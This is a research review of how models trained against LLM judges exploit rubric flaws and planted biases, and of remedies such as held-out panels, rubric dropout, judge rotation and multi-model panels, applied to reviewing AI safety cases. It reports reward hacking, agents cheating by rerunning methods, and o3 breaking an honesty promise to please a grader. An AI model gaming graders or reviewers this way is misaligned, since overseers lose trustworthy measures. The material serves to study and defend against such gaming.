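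By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected most of the new credits. Models two and four times as large showed the same rise on the medical questions. The strong judge did much better, but the panel still unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of its new credits.

A rising rate does not necessarily mean that the model is getting better at fooling the judge. Once real improvement slows, fewer of the new credits are deserved, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of them. But the model also got worse. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the weak judge's model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter, but its table gives a fifth). The strong judge's model reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Training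 with the weak judge therefore produced real improvement before the scores diverged, and most of that improvement remained.

The judges' error rates before training were a poor guide to how far apart they would end up. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as GPT-OSS-120B and less than four times as many science criteria. Over the course of training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The two comparisons define a wrong credit slightly differently, since the first counts credits that a majority of the panel rejected and the second counts only those the panel rejected unanimously. Still, the difference suggests that training amplifies a judge's weaknesses.

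Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35% it credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the right one. These proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. They conclude that the failures come from rubric grading in general rather than one model's blind spots, which would make them shared errors in the two-error model. The evidence for that is thin. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence cause for each case, under instructions to leave out the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into a few broad types. Two judges can fail in the same general ways on different answers, and the count includes only errors the panel caught.

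The panel also has limits. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. On separate answers graded by medical and science experts, each member scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of grading accuracy with a maximum of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and so did the panel's unanimous rejections. Three leading models together were no closer to the experts than the strong training judge was alone, although experts also disagree among themselves. The panel was also not fully separate from the training judges by model family, since GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as both judges.

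### Which of a judge's flaws an author finds

A judge has many flaws, and an author trained against it will exploit only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether the exploited flaws can be predicted. They trained a small model on math problems, with a judge that compared each answer to a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For 14 of these junk patterns, they measured how often the model produced the pattern before training and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure.

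The training runs used 256 answers per step. If the model writes a pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern is rewarded about three times per step. If the model writes another pattern only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that pattern is rewarded about once per step. The model should learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second exposes a worse flaw in the judge.

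Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that pattern in only six. A judge that was 97.9% accurate in ordinary use was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a judge that was 93.3% accurate was exploited in one of three. Blocking the exploited pattern by rule did not help much. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues tried it, the model switched to another pattern, and the first exploitation came only 10 and 20 steps later.

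All of this happened on hard problems, where the model rarely earned a reward honestly, so an accepted junk answer stood out from the others in its group. A developer whose system is unsafe faces something similar, because no honest draft will win approval. But the setting was artificial. The original model almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning, and the runs without planting showed no exploitation. Language models write confident, well-organized prose all the time without any planting, so a reviewer who overvalues it has a flaw that models will often trigger, even if the reviewer is generally accurate.

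In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the judge by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They recorded the score without the bonus separately. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus. It started at step 68 for blessings in health answers, but not until step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task. The model exploited features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers early in training. A panel that checked the self-praise run at step 400 would have been right to find nothing wrong, but its finding would have been out of date within 100 steps.

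Another AI judge can also miss the damage. The model that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares two answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator has preferences similar to the flawed judge's.

How well an exploit transfers to a new judge may depend on how good the first judge was. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested a small judge from the Llama family on wrong answers that had fooled judges from the Qwen family. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge mostly failed, while those that had fooled the larger ones worked in part. Larger judges within a family also accepted fewer wrong answers. If this holds more widely, a better drafting judge leaves fewer errors in the text, but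 the remaining errors are harder for the next reviewer to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues argued. The evidence is slight, since it comes from a single Llama judge of about three billion parameters, and the figures for the largest Qwen judge include some answers that were correct.

### A new reviewer with the same criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and from the version that had learned from the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't have it.

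The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and about one point lower for overall quality. This is probably because criteria for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for what it should avoid, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. A rubric can list the facts that a good answer contains, but there are too many ways for an answer to be wrong, bloated or misleading to list them all. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

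A stronger judge reduced this problem but did not solve it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge, compared with 1.65 with the weak one.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to score answers on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. Some of their preference for the original follows from that last instruction. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not have experts compare the two sets of answers. The reversal therefore shows that the verdict depends heavily on the criteria, but not which verdict is right.

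In the experiment on rewritten papers, replacing one conference's instructions with another's removed very little of the gain. Those conferences all ask for roughly the same things in a paper. Here, the panel's verdict reversed because the second set of criteria penalized what the first had ignored. A held-out reviewer who works from the author's checklist will catch criteria the author only pretended to meet, but will miss problems the checklist doesn't cover.

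Checklists for safety cases can easily have the same bias. A checklist might require that a case name its threat models, support each claim with evidence and explain why human oversight would apply to an AI, but a case with the false premise in the Knight Capital example could meet all of these requirements. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a case could instead start without a checklist, write down what would have to be true for the conclusion to fail, and look for it in the case. Nobody appears to have tested this on safety cases, and an author who learned the reviewer's private questions could write to satisfy those too. Another option is to vary the criteria as the work goes on, as in a training method called Rubric Dropout, which the next section covers.

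### An alarm or a gate

A held-out panel can serve as a gate, which reads the finished case and decides whether it passes. It can also serve as an alarm, which checks drafts along the way and warns when the drafting judge's scores no longer track quality. An alarm is tempting because the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it in every run, so it never gave a reason to stop. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score was 0.246 before training, levelled off at about 0.379 from step 250 and ended at 0.360.

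Consulting the panel once does little harm. A developer who lets the panel choose the best of a run's 19 checkpoints learns just over four bits of information about the panel's preferences, compared with the million graded answers that the training judge supplied. The trouble comes when the developer adjusts the judge or the rubric, trains again and consults the panel again, or when the author of a safety case rewrites the section that the panel flagged. After enough rounds, the surviving version is the one the panel happened not to object to, so the panel has helped to shape it even if it only ever answered yes or no.

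A forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues for using such detectors as gates. In its example, 90% of a developer's ideas for training an aligned AI are bad, but the developer has a fairly good test. Suppose that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. That chance stays the same however many models the developer rejects first, because each one is a fresh attempt. If the developer trains on the test result instead, a model can learn to pass without becoming aligned. The post compares this to offering a million pounds on the street to anyone who can say a certain phrase in French. The first passer-by will look up the translation, so the test no longer finds French speakers.

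If a system is unsafe, every reworded version of its safety case argues for the same false conclusion. Suppose that 90% of safety cases are sound, and that a reviewer passes 90% of sound cases and 10% of flawed ones. With one submission each, 1.2% of the approved cases are flawed. If authors can reword and resubmit rejected cases, up to ten tries in total, and each verdict is independent, 65% of the flawed cases get through and 6.7% of the approved cases are flawed. With unlimited tries, every case is eventually approved and the figure reaches 10%. Verdicts on similar drafts are not independent, which slows this increase, but comments that tell authors what to change speed it up.

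*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held out for evaluation, and that developers can still measure only what their held-out measures cover. For a safety case, this means deciding before the first draft which reviewers will help improve it and which will only judge whether to approve it. The section on test sets and leaderboards covers ways to keep a held-out check useful for longer.

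Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports how a check becomes less reliable as a model optimizes against it. Wahi ran systems, mostly for reviewing contracts, in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise a judge's score. In one system, the share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the optimizer added a stock preamble full of terms the judge rewarded, but the system was no better at finding defects. Wahi also added a separate reviewer, which could reject an edit and give its reasons up to three times. Wahi concedes that an edit accepted on the third try may only be better tailored to that reviewer. The system's automatic checks stopped or reversed an edit in 13 cases. In six of these, the reviewer had approved the edit and it then made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

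Tuning a judge on a small sample has the same weakness. Wahi adjusted the instructions of a code-quality judge until its scores matched those of senior engineers on 12 of 15 code directories (80%). With the same instructions, the judge matched the labels on 51.9% of the full set of 54, which includes the original 15. If it still matched the same 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the engineers scored only the original 15 and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

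Wahi protects the held-out cases by fixing them at the start and returning only their overall pass rate. In the largest set, edits raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases used for tuning and by 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this the one result that supports a claim of real improvement, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 held-out cases. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi calls their scores "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement." A panel reading one safety case has even less data, since three reviewers produce three verdicts, while Mahmoud and colleagues could average over 300 questions at each checkpoint.

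Some warning signs can be measured without consulting the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the model's instructions, collected ten answers per question, and compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method also saves money, because the panel needs 900 calls per checkpoint and about 17,000 per run, even if one call covers a whole rubric. But it requires access to the author model's probabilities, and it cannot detect gaps in the rubric. With the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, although the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

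Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs to estimate when a model starts exploiting a bias in the scoring. The agent is given the questions, answers, rubrics and scores, but not the scores without the bonus that the bias adds. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average across six runs, while simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six. Every run had a single planted bias that the model did exploit, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A similar agent could compare successive drafts of a safety case and flag wording that becomes more common as the score rises, without consulting the reviewers who decide on approval.

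### Gains that did carry over

Optimizing against a measure does not always spoil it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. The agents tried one method after another for up to 48 hours per problem, aiming for the best combined score on three to five public benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, nor the name of a further benchmark that Chen and colleagues held out.

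The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems. But Chen and colleagues also used that benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so, as they acknowledge, it became part of the selection. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, which they had not yet used to choose any method. In Petri, one model invents scenarios to provoke misbehavior and a judge grades the conversation. The chosen methods also beat the untrained model there on almost every problem.

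The number of benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero overall. When agents optimized for a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two similar tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Three teams that each optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark gained almost nothing on the others. This supports using several different judges while drafting.

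Harder optimization still brought diminishing returns. On the 1-to-10 Petri scale for deception, where lower is safer, one of the worst methods scored 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and moving from there to the top changed the Petri scores little. The pattern is only suggestive because it rests on audits of four methods for each of two problems.

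The agents also found by themselves the simplest way to inflate a score, which is to resubmit an unchanged method and try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were reruns of this kind. One rerun reached the top three for its problem.

These results were better than those of the rubric experiments partly because the judges were grading what a trained model did on a benchmark, and the agents could not raise that score by persuasion. Reviewers of a safety case also have to grade the author's argument. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

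A later experiment in the same paper shows how easily a held-out test can become the score being optimized. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to raise an early version of Claude Opus 4.8's score on Petri, which had been the untouched test in the main experiments. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Because Petri guided more than 50 rounds of changes, the 65% needs confirmation from an audit that played no part in them.

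## Changing the criteria or the judge from round to round

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. If one criterion asks for a well-organized answer, a model can get that credit every time by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. Changing the criteria or the judge between rounds makes the trick work less reliably.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing rotation directly. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who had papers rewritten for AI reviewers.) The study changed the criteria at every training step but kept the same judge, so it didn't test changing the judge, which a developer might also mean by rotating reviewers.

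### Hiding part of the rubric

They trained small open models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical and science questions, using long rubrics that averaged nearly 30 criteria. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge from the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. They used the rubric method from the previous section, with 16 answers to each question, and added one step. After the judge marked every criterion for an answer in a single call, the program randomly removed a share of the criteria, for example half, but always kept at least three. Only the remaining criteria counted toward the reward.

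At every step, the program picks a new set of criteria to drop, and it drops the same ones for all 16 answers. Otherwise an answer could win just because it was graded on easier criteria.

Yang and colleagues measured quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another model family, and did not use its scores in the training reward. Every 20 training steps, it graded the model's answers to separate sets of medical and science questions, using full rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics.

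Removing criteria one by one can leave a requirement in place, because long rubrics contain duplicates. One medical rubric in the training data grades answers about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria concern the upper age limit. One requires the answer to say that the injury becomes less common after five and very rare after seven, another that it declines sharply after about five, and the third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit" with the same facts. If the program removes eight of the 16 criteria at random, it removes all three only 10% of the time, so at least one usually still rewards the same content. If the program instead removes each criterion independently with probability f, all r copies of a requirement disappear with probability fʳ, which is 12.5% for three copies at f = 50%.

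Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together. Before training, a program grouped criteria with closely similar wording. Each group was then removed about half the time, so that the whole requirement disappeared at once. At the same nominal rate of 50%, this raised the strong judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points out of 100 in the six comparisons they report.

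A safety-case checklist could easily have the same redundancy. If it had three differently worded questions about human oversight, the same reassuring paragraph would keep scoring well unless the developer withheld all three questions at once.

Hiding criteria at random may help by making the reward for narrow improvements noisier, even though each criterion still counts in proportion to its weight over many steps. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, a standard deviation of 5, while the second answer's lead has a standard deviation of only about 1.6. Training makes slower progress on a noisy signal, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a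 broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the calculation leaves out a later step in which the algorithm rescales the rewards.

### How much of the decline it removed

| Questions | Model size (parameters) | Full rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
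| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Medical | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

*The strong judge's score out of 100, averaged over steps 400 to 600.*

Rotation had its largest effect on science questions with the largest model. All three versions peaked near step 200 and then got worse. By step 600, the strong judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 points with about 30% of the criteria hidden and 16.4 points with about 50% hidden. Hiding about 50% of the criteria therefore reduced the decline by 5.1 points, or about a quarter.

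The effects on medical questions were smaller. The largest model's score fell 3.0 points from its peak to the average of its last 200 steps with the full rubric, and 1.4 points with half of it hidden. The smallest model gained nothing from hiding half the criteria. Yang and colleagues tried hiding 60% only with the largest model on medical questions, and it did half a point worse than with the full rubric. They had expected such a limit, because a small enough sample of criteria no longer covers everything that makes an answer good.

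Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, and the one setting that was repeated gave inconsistent results. Yang and colleagues trained the middle-sized medical model twice with half the criteria hidden. The first run scored 26.2, which is 3.0 points better than the full rubric and the largest medical gain in the table. The second scored 23.1, almost the same as the full rubric. They report that removing criteria in blocks beat the second run by 2.8 points, but it lost by 1.1 in the first pair of runs. So the medical gains could all be luck. The science gains are more believable, because all six are positive and the largest is more than twice the difference between those two medical runs.

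Rotating the criteria did little to stop the training judge from accepting weak answers, because the same lenient judge marked whichever criteria remained. In the science runs with the largest model, it wrongly credited 37.3% of the criteria, by the strong judge's standard, when it used the full rubric, and 29.5% when half the criteria were hidden.

Hiding criteria costs almost nothing. The judge already marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs only a small change to how the program adds up the reward. The strong judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge for the text it reads and 25 times as much for the text it writes. Over 600 steps on science questions, the training judge graded roughly 600,000 answers, and using the strong judge for all of them would have been very expensive. The strong judge graded only about 21,000, as an occasional check.

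Using those 21,000 grades to stop training when the strong judge's score peaked would have avoided the whole 21.5-point decline, while rotation avoided 5.1 points of it. Developers can also combine the two measures, although the peak was only 2.3 points higher with half the criteria hidden. A developer with the resources for a held-out check and a stopping rule should start with those, then add rotation, which takes little extra effort.

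Hiding criteria may also help less with written drafts than with training. A model in training receives only a number and has to be rewarded many times before it forms a habit, but an author who reads once that a premise is "too sweeping" can keep catering to that objection after the reviewer has moved to other criteria. To get the same effect in drafting, the reviewer would have to keep the hidden criteria out of every comment, and the author would have to go through many more rounds than a safety case normally gets.

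### Five known reviewers add up to one average reviewer

Rotating the reviewers has a similar limit. Suppose an author has worked with the same five reviewers long enough to learn how each responds to a confident tone, a long reference list or a caveat. The author doesn't know who will read the next draft, so the best plan is to write for the average of the five. Yang and colleagues describe their method in these terms, as training on the average over all the partial rubrics the program could draw.

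Averaging across reviewers reduces only the errors they don't share. In the two-error model from the first section, the shared error has variance ρ and the reviewer-specific error has variance 1 − ρ. Averaging k reviewers partly cancels the specific errors, so the variance of the total error falls to ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. It never falls below ρ, however many reviewers join the rotation, because they all make the shared error in the same direction.

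The table applies this to an author who writes 100 equally sound wordings, learns how every reviewer in the rotation rates each one, and keeps the one with the best average rating. The correlation between reviewers' ratings is 0.4.

| Reviewers used while drafting | Inflation with one of those reviewers | Inflation with a reviewer the author has never met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
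| 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

*Expected score inflation, in standard deviations of one reviewer's error.*

If a drafting reviewer also decides on approval, going from one reviewer to five cuts the inflation from 2.5 to 1.8. Having one reviewer whom the author has never met decide instead cuts it to 1.0 without any rotation, because that reviewer had no influence on the wording.

The rise in the last column is less expected. Inflation with the newcomer is higher after the author has satisfied five reviewers than after only one. The five reviewers' individual errors largely cancel, so the author's choice follows their shared error more closely, and the newcomer makes that error too. Passing a varied group of reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if the author had many tries at pleasing them.

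Rotation can still help with drafting, because real drafts also differ in soundness. If soundness varies between drafts as much as one reviewer's error does, then choosing by the average of five reviewers instead of one makes the chosen draft about 0.26 standard deviations sounder and adds only about 0.10 to its inflation with a new reviewer. An honest author with a basically sound case benefits from this, but an author whose conclusion is false has no sound draft to find and gets only the inflation.

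The table also assumes that the author learns all five opinions of every wording. With only a handful of rounds and one reviewer per round, the author learns only one opinion of each wording and cannot work out the average. Rotation protects best in the first few rounds, before the author knows the pool. Replacing reviewers with new ones would keep the author from getting to know the pool, but a developer soon runs out of new reviewers when only a few companies make models good enough to review a safety case. Mandatory rotation of human auditors, covered in a later section, also depends on a supply of new auditors.

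### Rotation when nobody is trying to please the judge

Rotating judges is also useful when no author is gaming anything, because some judges are more generous than others. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models answered 80 two-part questions from a public benchmark, and the same five models then graded all the answers from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash gave an average grade of 8.99, while GPT-5.2 gave the same answers an average of 7.55. Three different models came first, depending on which judge did the grading.

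The proposed remedy is to assign five judges in a fixed cycle. The first judge grades the first answer, the second grades the second, and the cycle restarts after the fifth. Every model then gets each judge equally often. If one judge scores a point higher than the group, this raises every model's average by the same amount, and the generous and strict judges cancel out. Drawing a judge at random for each answer balances the judges only roughly, since one model may happen to get the generous judge more often.

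With five gradings per question, the cycle made the average scores 27–40% less variable than random assignment did. Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. This happened 51% of the time with a single judge, 33% with random judges and 20% with the cycle. It happened 27% of the time when all five judges graded one answer per question, which takes the same number of gradings. The cycle costs no more than a single judge, assuming all the judges charge about the same.

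The standard of comparison here is the average of the same five judges, so any error they all make counts as correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the panel against human experts. The models also had no chance to adapt to their judges, so the experiment does not measure score inflation.

Cycling through reviewers helps a safety case much less than it helps a benchmark. Differences in reviewers' strictness cancel out over hundreds of benchmark gradings, but a safety case read by one reviewer is fully exposed to that reviewer's generosity or strictness. A regulator with many cases could use a cycle to treat companies evenly over the years, but each reviewer still needs a separate pass mark for any single decision.

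Resubmission makes things worse. The weakest model in the experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged 7.13 across the five judges, but Llama 3.3 gave it 8.39 and it gave itself 8.02. If the five judges' averages were scores for a single case with a pass mark of 8, three reviewers would reject the case and two would accept it. If the author could resubmit after each rejection and the next reviewer in the cycle started afresh, the case would pass by the fourth attempt at the latest, without any rewording. It would only have to satisfy the most generous reviewer in the pool, rather than the average one. A developer who rotates the reviewers who approve cases would need a rule that a rejection stands until someone has answered the objection behind it, whoever reads the next version.

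### What succeeds with every reviewer

The most serious objection to rotation is that it may teach authors a more general way to game reviewers. Suppose a trick adds 3 points with one reviewer in five and nothing with the others, while a habit adds 1 point with all five. Training with only the reviewer who rewards the trick would favor the trick. Under an even rotation, the trick averages 0.6 points and the habit 1 point, so training favors the habit. This is an improvement if the habit is arguing soundly, but the habit could also be working out what the current reviewer rewards and supplying it.

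Theoretical work on reinforcement learning gives this worry some support. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest example, a trait that was correlated with high reward became more common even though the reward did not depend on it. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, even a tendency that starts out very rare comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

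*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research (an AI safety organization), OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a large model can pick up such a strategy. A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intent behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To distinguish them, the team trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who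 prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each leaning toward what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little.

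Højmark and colleagues add that widening the range of training tasks may not fix this. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on cases where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. But a model that correctly guesses each grader's preferences scores well in all of those cases, so training doesn't penalize it.

Applying this to rotating reviewers is an inference, because the o3 run did not compare one grader with several. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained under changing reviewers seeks reward more than a model trained under one. If the inference holds, a held-out reviewer is also a weaker safeguard. The two copies of o3 changed their behavior after reading about a grader, without receiving any score from it. An AI author could likewise study a reviewer's published guidelines and past reviews, so a reviewer who has never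 commented on a draft may still be predictable.

The best reply comes from the dropout experiment, where rotation favored content because content satisfied many criteria at once. When most criteria reward substance, a model can do well on any selection of them by answering the question. With half the criteria hidden, the largest science model met 55.9% of the criteria that asked for a comparison, up from 41.9%, and 64.8% of those that asked about limitations, up from 52.4%. For criteria that asked for examples, the gain was only 3.9 points. The model trained on the full rubric had drifted toward repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training all its science answers ran to the maximum length.

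Rotation might also reduce reward-seeking if it gives the model fewer chances to benefit from cheating. Højmark and colleagues found that training an open model to cheat on tests made it much more responsive to graders. Its behavior shifted toward what the grader favored by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before the training. Hiding criteria reduced the share of undeserved credit, and so the reward for cheating, but only by about a fifth on the science questions.

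The o3 result may not apply to every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The study was a course project on one model, so it shows that the effect is not universal but does little to explain why o3 had it.

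The reply is convincing about the quality of the answers, but much less so about the model that wrote them. A strong judge found more substance in the answers, which is what a developer wants from a safety case. But a model that writes good answers only because it expects a competent grader would have produced the same scores. The difference would appear in the parts of a safety case that no reviewer can check, where such a model has no reason to be careful. Models of eight billion parameters may also be too small to reason about their graders at all. A developer who rotates reviewers could at least run the two-copy test on the author model before and after, and avoid telling it who will read the next draft.

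## Panels of different models: nine judges worth about two

Rotation uses one reviewer at a time, whereas a panel can outvote a mistake that only one member makes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that if voters are independent and each is right more often than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Language models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, so they don't meet his condition of independence.

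### Counting the independent votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. This is a small version of what a safety case reviewer does when deciding whether a claim follows from the evidence. Each of the 1,000 pairs already had answers from 100 people, and the most common answer counted as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

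Kohli wrote down each judge's record as a list of 1,000 ones and zeros, with a one for every mistake, and compared the lists. Two lists have a correlation of 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same pairs. The average over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys turns this into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's:

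effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.56, so a panel with this correlation can't be worth more than about 2.6 independent judges, however large it is. Five judges are already worth 1.96 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), compared with fewer than one pair expected in the whole set if the judges had been independent. The nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. With independent judges, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would be wrong.

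The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right on about 94%. On three other tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But a developer needs a set of cases with known answers to find the best judge.

Some of the shared errors may be disputes about meaning. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the pairs on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on these tasks, though that comparison favors people because their own majority defined the right answer.

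Using more and newer models did not help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on three of the same tasks. (This is not the Li team that simulated a conference.) The 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, and all of them were wrong on 38 of 1,000 pairs in the task described above. Their average correlations, calculated back from the formula, were between 0.43 and 0.49, higher on every task than for Kohli's nine judges. Part of the increase may come from closely related models, since the panel had four each from Alibaba, Google, Moonshot and Zhipu.

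Li and colleagues also tested how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among people, which doesn't require a single right answer. By that measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

### What averaging cancels and what it leaves

The first panels used against over-optimization, in 2023 and 2024, were made of reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recounts this history. Coste and colleagues found that combining several reward models cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score, could greatly reduce over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that panels protect better when their members are built on separately pretrained models than when the members differ only in their final training. Even the better panels did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. Ramé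 and colleagues merged the members' weights into a single model, which takes less computation to run than a panel.

In Afrin and Shihab's mathematical analysis, as in the two-error model, averaging across judges shrinks only the judge-specific part of the error. Disagreement between judges also reflects only that part, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

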